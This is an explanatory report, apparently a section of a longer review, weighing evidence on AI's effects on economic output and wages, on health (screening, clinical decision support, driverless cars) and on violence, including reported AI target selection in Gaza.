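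## Wealth: output, wages and who gains

There is better data on output and jobs than on any other part of quality of life, and economists have estimated how large the U.S. economy would have been without the AI boom. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). AI can add to GDP when companies spend money building it and when people use it to produce more, though so far the spending is much easier to see.

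### What data centres add

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare what happened with a counterfactual in which spending had stayed on trend, and found that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

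Imports explain most of the difference. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and buys $75 million of the equipment abroad, investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract $75 million for imports, and GDP rises by $25 million. Furman assumes that imports also account for 75% of spending across the boom as a whole, since about 90% of the computers come from abroad but only about 10% of the construction. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or roughly 0.3%.

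Rising share prices have added about as much again, because people spend more when their shares gain value. Including this spending, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. If the building and the share gains both ended, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year. University of Hawaiʻi News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion, that growth would be slower without AI but the country would not be in recession.

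These estimates are far below a figure that circulated a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The calculation did not adjust for imported equipment or for what would have happened without the investment. Furman guessed at the time that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced about half as much growth in other industries. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment raised demand much more than GDP in 2025.

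A 0.6% rise in GDP does not mean that living standards have risen by the same amount. Shareholders and people who found work because of the boom have already gained, but a data centre benefits other households only when it produces something they want. This is why Jones and Klenow's welfare measure counts consumption instead of output. Until then, the data centre uses money and materials that could have gone elsewhere. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the boom has made memory chips more expensive. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases pushed up headline inflation.

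### Productivity since 2023

Furman's simulation leaves out any gain from using AI. That gain should eventually appear in labour productivity (output per hour worked), which largely determines how much people can consume in the long run for a given amount of work.

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 1.4% in the previous quarter and 5.2% a year earlier. Growth over twelve months is steadier, at 2.2% in the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and 2.1% in the year to the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

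A longer comparison, from San Francisco Fed research described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), shows a clear improvement:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

The San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 points of the latest 2.5% growth to capital investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment. That is nearly double what these contributed before, so they account for about 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. This leaves about 0.4 points for everything else, including AI, though some of AI's contribution may be counted under capital investment, which includes companies' new servers.

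The best evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average since 2010 is 7.7%. Software companies were early users of AI, so a gain should appear there first. However, a data centre needs few staff, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody works more efficiently. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers.

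In March 2026, after a large upward revision, the economist Alex Imas also came to find the national figures persuasive. Imas had earlier written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains seen in individual studies were not yet visible in national data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% because people had worked fewer hours than it thought, not because they had produced more.

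In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck uses this slowdown in hours to argue against crediting AI with the growth in productivity. Output has grown at about the same pace as before the pandemic, while growth in hours worked has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. Luck attributes the slowdown to firms keeping more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then hiring less. The industries that had kept the most surplus staff later cut back most on hours, whereas none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would cut back most. If he is right, this productivity growth will stop once the surplus is gone.

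Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024, when few firms used AI, so they rule out a large early effect but are of little use for judging 2026. The slowdown in hours also need not come from surplus staff. According to Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, the American labour force hardly grew in 2025, which would also have limited hiring. Luck also notes that total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a large AI effect unless firms are doing a lot of uncounted work to reorganise, as the J-curve theory suggests.

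A bigger problem for the optimists is that productivity growth picked up in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the causes mostly predate generative AI. AI could be helping to keep growth high now, but it is very unlikely to have started the rise.

### From one task to the whole economy

How large an effect should we expect? Economists often use a simple formula:

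productivity gain = share of work tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks × labour's share of costs

If AI helps with work that accounts for 5% of all wages and cuts the cost of that work by 20%, the wage bill for the same output falls by 1%. Wages are about 60% of total costs, so the economy can produce the same amount for 0.6% less.

Early workplace experiments found improvements of about 25% to 56%, depending on the job. If these are gains in output per hour, they correspond to time savings of 20% and 36%, because someone who works 25% faster needs only 80% of the time. Ignoring the cost of the AI itself, the formula gives:

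| Share of tasks affected | Time saved on them | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 36% | 5.4% |

Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of the data, cites a 2023 estimate that AI could automate 25% of work. Actual use is much lower, although surveys differ on how much lower. In February 2026, 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, compared with 69% of firms in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives, described in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Wording alone can make a large difference. When the Census Bureau started asking about AI in "any business function" instead of in producing goods and services, the share rose from 10% to 17%. Both surveys count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. *AI, Productivity, and Work*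 (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption by American firms as widespread but shallow.

The 5% row is therefore probably closest to the present, though no official survey measures the share of tasks. A gain of 0.6% since early 2023 is a little under 0.2 points a year. That would fit within the 0.4 points left over in the San Francisco Fed's breakdown, but it is no larger than the March revision, so national statistics could not confirm it.

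These are gains in the level of productivity, and they grow as AI spreads to more tasks. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how far it will spread. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who wrote in 2024 that it was "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that AI models were then meant to perform. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains could be massive. Models can do far more now than in 2024, so they could affect a larger share of tasks, but firms still have to change how they work.

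The formula can also overstate or understate the gains from AI. It may overstate them because it assumes that people use the time they save for more work, which The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* questions. Rinehart (2026) also told the US Senate that quality can fall when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. The formula may understate the gains because it covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, while the executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey attributed their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand. But the measured gains at their firms were smaller than the ones they perceived, much as the programmers in METR's trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed.

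### Jobs and pay

In Census Bureau data that Goldschlag reviews, more than 95% of employers reported that AI had not changed how many people they employ, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. However, employers may not know how many people they would have employed without AI, and an average can hide losses among particular workers.

The most discussed evidence of such losses concerns people starting their careers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The comparison controlled for anything that affected a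 whole firm equally, such as weak sales. Pay hardly changed, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young workers.

The 13% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 13% of these jobs. Higher interest rates or a correction after the technology industry's pandemic hiring spree may also have affected junior programmers at every firm. Goldschlag mentions remote work as another possible cause, since many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek found recent weakness among young workers with and without degrees, which suggests that part of the problem is a poor job market for young people in general.

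Government surveys have not settled whether AI is reducing employment. Goldschlag cites one analysis of the Current Population Survey that found little relation between exposure to AI and employment, and another that linked exposure to higher unemployment and shorter hours. The survey covers about 65,000 households a month, too few to track programmers in their early twenties. A separate analysis found no significant change in how workers are distributed across occupations, so any displacement by AI is not yet large enough to reshape the labour market.

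Some of the best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. In their 2025 paper, they found no effect on average earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. This is compatible with the American payroll study if employers keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners. The Danish study also covers an earlier period, when AI tools were weaker. Carollo and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to mid-2026, conclude that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but only a small one on the labour market as a whole.

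Even if AI raises productivity, pay need not rise by as much. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at a rate of 3.6%, while labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.7%. Hourly pay therefore grew at about 2.9%, and with inflation above 2%, its purchasing power rose by less than 1%. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but if productivity kept outpacing real pay by this much, most of the benefit would go to the owners of firms.

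### What people did with time saved at home

Wage and output figures don't measure what people do with AI in their own time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households mostly used ChatGPT alongside productive activities such as studying, looking for a job or researching a purchase. After adopting it, they spent about as much time as before on these activities but much more on online leisure.

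Blank and colleagues looked at which websites each household visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used this to predict how useful a chatbot would be to it. They then compared how browsing changed in households with high and low predicted usefulness. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because someone who loses a job, for example, might start using ChatGPT and also change what they do online. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and raised its share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points.

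Estimating how much more efficient ChatGPT made people requires knowing how households normally divide extra time online. Rainfall helps measure this because it changes how long people spend browsing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. People who adopted ChatGPT put more of their time into leisure than this pattern would predict. Under a model of household time use, the difference implies that they became between 76% and 176% more efficient at productive tasks.

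The direction of this result is plausible, but a small bias could change its size a lot. A household that scored one standard deviation higher on predicted usefulness was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. To estimate the effect of adoption, the researchers in effect multiply the difference between households by 40. The estimated 4.5-fold increase in leisure browsing therefore comes from a difference of only about 4%. If half of that difference would have appeared without ChatGPT, adoption would have only roughly doubled leisure browsing.

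It is also unclear what the added leisure browsing replaced. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so it must have replaced something the data do not cover, such as television, phone use or sleep. Blank and colleagues treat the extra leisure as a gain in welfare. It probably is for many people, but the students who would have paid to shut down TikTok show that online leisure is not always a benefit. Blank and colleagues also cite a study of paid work with the opposite result, in which people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure.

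### Shareholders, chip makers and poor countries

The clearest financial gains so far have gone to shareholders. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These gains have probably widened differences in wealth, because richer households own most shares. The gains also depend on profits that investors expect but companies have not yet earned. A Federal Reserve (2026) note contrasts the strong response of financial markets with output and jobs data, which show limited signs of broad change.

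Blank and colleagues found that richer and younger American households adopted ChatGPT faster, and that the gap was widening. Microsoft estimates that AI use is nearly twice as common in the Global North as in the Global South, and that this gap is also growing.

Income from selling AI is even more concentrated. A few American companies dominate the development of leading models, and the countries that make chips and servers earn much of what American companies spend on data centres. A poor country that makes neither models nor hardware has to import its AI. At $240 a year, a chatbot subscription costs about 6% of average income in Benin and 0.4% in Kuwait. The actual share in Benin is higher, because the income figure is adjusted upward for lower local prices and the subscription price is not. Free chatbots avoid this cost, and so do freely downloadable models, many of which are Chinese.

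The task formula also implies a smaller gain in most poor countries, where more people farm, build or trade in markets and fewer work at a desk. If AI helped with 2% of tasks instead of 5%, with the same time saving and labour share, productivity would rise by 0.24% instead of 0.6%. Poor countries could still gain more from each use, because someone with no accountant or agricultural adviser within reach may have no other source of advice, while a user in Denmark could ask a professional. But the main studies of output, wages and time use come from rich countries, and none shows that AI has yet raised average incomes in a poor one.

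## Health: from clinical trials to death rates

Better health has to pass through more steps than higher output. For an AI tool to lengthen lives, it has to be accurate, clinicians or patients have to act on it, illness or death has to fall as a result, and the tool has to reach enough people to move national figures. The steps multiply:

fall in deaths = share of deaths due to the condition × share of patients reached × share of advice acted on × fall in risk when people act on it

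Suppose a disease causes 2% of a country's deaths, an AI tool reaches half the patients, clinicians act on 60% of its advice, and acting on it cuts a patient's risk of dying from the disease by 20%. Total deaths would fall by 0.12%. In a country with three million deaths a year, that is 3,600 fewer deaths, but a bad flu season could easily hide the drop.

A chatbot's medical accuracy may do little to help the people who use it. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public worked through invented medical scenarios. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in about a third, no better than people who used a search engine or other usual sources.

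### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

In a trial described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and had 44% less reading to do. But some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These should become less common if screening catches more of the dangerous cancers.

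*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, a statistically significant difference, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm.

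With AI, screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. The trial therefore completes only part of the third step. It has not shown that fewer women die, which would take many more years of follow-up. The reading time saved is still useful where radiologists are scarce.

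Reaching patients is less of an obstacle in breast screening, because national programmes already invite most women of the right age. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers about 460,000 women in Germany. Cancer detection was about 18% higher with AI, but radiologists chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than the Swedish one.

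### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some clinical officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open a red warning before continuing.

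In the first evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several members of the team worked for Penda or OpenAI.

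Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with patients' recovery as its main outcome, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

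The clinicians without AI did slightly better in those raw figures, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but a modest benefit is still possible.

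Expert reviewers were much more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used AI. This improvement did not show up clearly in patients' recovery because treatment failed for only one patient in 50 in either group, which left little to improve, and because clinicians often disregarded the tool. Reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

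Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare (14 with AI and 17 without). Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The two-week follow-up was also too short to capture some of the benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If that child had seemed well for two more weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial whether or not she had caught the defect.

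The AI cost about four cents per patient and saved 15 cents on antibiotics, so even a small health gain would be cheap. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models, though a better model alone would not make clinicians follow its advice.

### When doctors lose practice

Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on such tools may lose skills, citing a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

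The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It also did not follow patients to see whether more of them developed cancer. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable. It would also distort trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI, because the results with AI would be compared with those of doctors whose skills had already declined from using it.

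At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned from the AI. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. One possible reason for the difference is that AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already written down, whereas the colonoscopy software points to a growth before the doctor has found it.

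### Drugs designed with AI

Medicines take longer to reach patients because they need years of human trials, however quickly AI finds the molecule. One of the best-documented examples is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both its biological target and the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. This result justifies a larger trial, but with only about 18 people in each group, it does not show that patients live longer on the drug.

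Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that came out of computer-guided design, had beaten a placebo in two large final-stage trials. Psoriasis rarely kills, so such a drug could improve many lives without changing life expectancy.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis can affect health without anyone having to follow an AI's advice, and crashes are themselves a health outcome. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company and publishes its mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and comes from Waymo's own research. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

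Outside researchers have since reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Driverless-car companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the company reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total.

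| Source | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's 2025 paper | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The last row comes from Waymo's own safety page. The 95% reduction is based on Waymo's cars having three crashes, when human drivers would be expected to have had 58. Allowing for chance variation in such a small count, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

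The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark because its cars drive mostly in the busier parts of the city. Neither result covers other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

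Injury figures for driverless cars are also lower partly because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so occupancy explains about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars on their way to customers do endanger fewer people, but their injury rate is a poor guide to what would happen if families rode in driverless cars every day.

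Nobody can yet say how much driverless cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports one death among the 78 more serious Waymo crashes it reviewed from August 2025 to March 2026. The motorcyclist who died had run into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

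### If every American car were driverless

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If deaths fell by 81%, like injury crashes in the IIHS study, about 29,700 people a year would survive. That is 8.7 for every 100,000 Americans. Over a 79-year life it removes a 0.69% chance of dying on the road, and if each victim loses 40 years, as in the earlier murder example, life expectancy rises by:

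0.0069 × 40 ≈ 0.27 years, or a little over three months

On Jones and Klenow's measure, this would be worth about as much as a permanent 1.7% rise in consumption. But very little driving is driverless. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American autonomous vehicles covered 187 million miles in 2025. All vehicles in the country covered about 3.3 trillion, so autonomous vehicles accounted for about one mile in 18,000.

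| Assumed fall in deaths | Lives saved a year if all driving were driverless | Gain in life expectancy | Gain at the 2025 share of miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 24,900 | 2.8 months | 7 minutes |
| 81% | 29,700 | 3.3 months | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 34,800 | 3.9 months | 9 minutes |

At their 2025 share of driving, driverless cars would have saved about two lives. Road deaths fell by about 2,600 that year, from 39,254, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, so almost all of the improvement had other causes. Autonomous mileage grew by a factor of about 3.3 in 2025, but three more years at that pace would bring it to only 0.2% of driving.

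The three-month estimate could be too high. The IIHS comparison left out motorways, and Waymo's main cities get hardly any snow. Cheap rides could also lead people to travel more, or to take a car instead of a train. But the estimate could also be too low, because human drivers cause most of the crashes that Waymos are in, and many of those wouldn't happen if the other cars were driverless too.

### What has moved life expectancy since 2019

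Even three months is small compared with recent changes in life expectancy. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then recovered to 79.0 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. The fall of 2.4 years was about nine times what a complete switch to driverless cars might add. COVID-19 explains most of the fall, and the decline in COVID-19 deaths explains most of the recovery. Fatal drug overdoses also dropped by about a quarter in 2024. ChatGPT was released as pandemic deaths were falling, so life expectancy would have risen in its first years even if nobody had used AI for health.

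The pandemic's effect on life expectancy also varied widely by region. The United Nations estimated in 2022 that between 2019 and 2021, life expectancy fell by almost three years in Latin America and the Caribbean and in Central and Southern Asia, but rose by 1.2 years in Australia and New Zealand. AI did not cause this gap, which is large enough to hide any difference AI made between regions.

The longer-standing gap between rich and poor countries is larger still. Life expectancy in Benin is 20 years lower than in Costa Rica, largely because more people in Benin die young, often of infections or in childbirth. A tool that prevented one of these deaths would add more years of life than one that found a cancer in a 70-year-old. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had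 already reached the health system. Better decisions could save some of these patients, but only if clinics have the medicine to treat them.

Driverless taxis have so far spread mainly in the United States and China. The Chinese service Apollo Go had covered more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China's government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI. The World Health Organization reports that about nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, where hardly anyone outside China can take a driverless taxi yet.

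## Peace: war deaths, violence and crime

AI can increase or reduce violence. Image-recognition software can guide a drone to a soldier, and it can also find landmines so that farmers can return to their fields. To learn which effect is larger, researchers need reliable counts of violence and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Existing counts are rougher than measures of income or life expectancy.

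### Counting the dead

The standard source on war deaths is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that gathers reports of individual attacks from news agencies, local media, aid organisations and social media. It covers fighting that involves at least one state, fighting between other armed groups such as drug cartels, and deliberate attacks on civilians. Fighting between a state and an opponent counts as a conflict once it kills 25 people in a calendar year.

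*UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) explains that coders give low, best and high estimates of deaths for each conflict. When sources disagree and none is clearly more reliable, the best estimate uses the lower number. The data leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war, and many attacks never reach the media, so the true toll is probably higher.

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 188,000 in 2024, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of the 2025 deaths. Africanews (2026) reports that about 60,000 more people died in and around El Fasher, a Sudanese city that paramilitaries besieged and captured. Together these made up 63% of the total. Without the El Fasher deaths, the total would have fallen slightly from 2024, to about 185,000.

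The number of conflicts involving a state has roughly doubled since 2010 and reached 65 in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. There were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*. Africa had 28 of these conflicts in 2024, Asia 17, the Middle East 10, Europe three and the Americas two, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

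### The Global Peace Index

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) combines war deaths, crime, political repression and military strength into one score for each of 163 countries. A lower score means a more peaceful country. Experts set the weights, giving 60% to peace within a country and 40% to peace with other countries. Deaths from internal conflict count for 6.3% of the score, deaths from external conflict for 7.1% and homicide for 5%, so these three counts of killing make up about 18%. Much of the rest covers conditions such as imprisonment, weapons and fear of crime.

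| Region | Average score, 2026 | Change in a year (+ is less peaceful) |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Central Europe | 1.632 | +0.010 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.900 | +0.018 |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 2.114 | −0.006 |
| North and Central America | 2.131 | +0.041 |
| South America | 2.161 | +0.045 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.283 | +0.005 |
| South Asia | 2.323 | +0.051 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.351 | +0.012 |

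The only region whose average score improved contains the world's deadliest war. This is partly because the average counts each country equally, so Moldova matters as much as Russia. A country also gets the worst possible score for deaths once they pass about 10,000 a year, so further deaths don't change the average.

Some of the inputs are also questionable. The indicator that improved most, both last year and since 2008, is the share of UN peacekeeping dues that countries pay, and it improved partly because there were fewer missions to pay for. China's score worsened sharply because the share of people who told Gallup they had been assaulted or mugged jumped from 6% to 23% in one year, which looks more like a change in the survey than a rise in crime. Analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit score political instability and relations with neighbours. A large language model with web search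 now scores the intensity of internal conflict, which is weighted as heavily as deaths from internal conflict. An update to the model could change a country's score even if nothing in the country had changed.

The average country's score has worsened every year since 2014, and by 6.5% since 2008. The indicators of ongoing conflict worsened by 18.5%, but the average homicide rate fell from 7.8 to 6.0 per 100,000 people. Homicide scores improved most in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and got slightly worse in the Americas. The results of about 30% of comparisons between two countries depend on the weights experts chose for the three groups of indicators.

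### How long a peace has to last

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence had declined over the centuries and that the decades since 1945 had been unusually free of major wars. Statisticians replied that such a calm period could easily occur by chance. Wars vary so much in size that the average depends on a few rare, enormous ones.

If wars on the scale of the world wars broke out once every 70 years on average, at a constant risk, the world would have a 31% chance (e^(−81/70)) of going 81 years without one, as it has since 1945. This period would have to last about 210 years before its probability fell below 5%, the usual threshold for calling something a trend.

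Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) makes a more careful version of this calculation, using wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the chance of a war and the spread of war sizes stay constant. Only five wars from the deadliest quarter actually began in the 64 years after 1939, and about 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least that quiet. Clauset estimated in a related 2018 paper that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

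*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, agrees with the statisticians that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds in the raw data on war sizes no decline in the risk of dying in battle, but it cites other work that finds a downward trend.

Pinker replies that he never treated the calm as a guarantee. His case rests partly on causes, such as trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war, which a model based only on dates and death counts leaves out. That is a fair point, and a test that needs two centuries of data would miss many real improvements. But the death counts can't settle the argument, so it depends on history and political science.

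The rise in war deaths since 2021 covers only a few years, so it is likewise weak evidence of a lasting change, and even weaker evidence that AI caused one. The number of conflicts is a better guide to the trend because one huge war cannot dominate it, but that number began rising long before armies used AI on a large scale.

### Target selection in Gaza

The most detailed reports of AI choosing human targets come from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that interviewed intelligence officers. They reported that a system called Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. Internal tests had reportedly found that 10% of people flagged were flagged by mistake, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants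 and describes its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence.

Supporters of such systems argue that they can spare civilians, because software can compare more information than a tired analyst and keep track of who is near a target. Critics reply that faster targeting leads to more strikes:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. The number of possible targets did grow. A former Israeli chief of staff said that another system, Habsora, produced 100 targets a day, up from about 50 per year before it was introduced.

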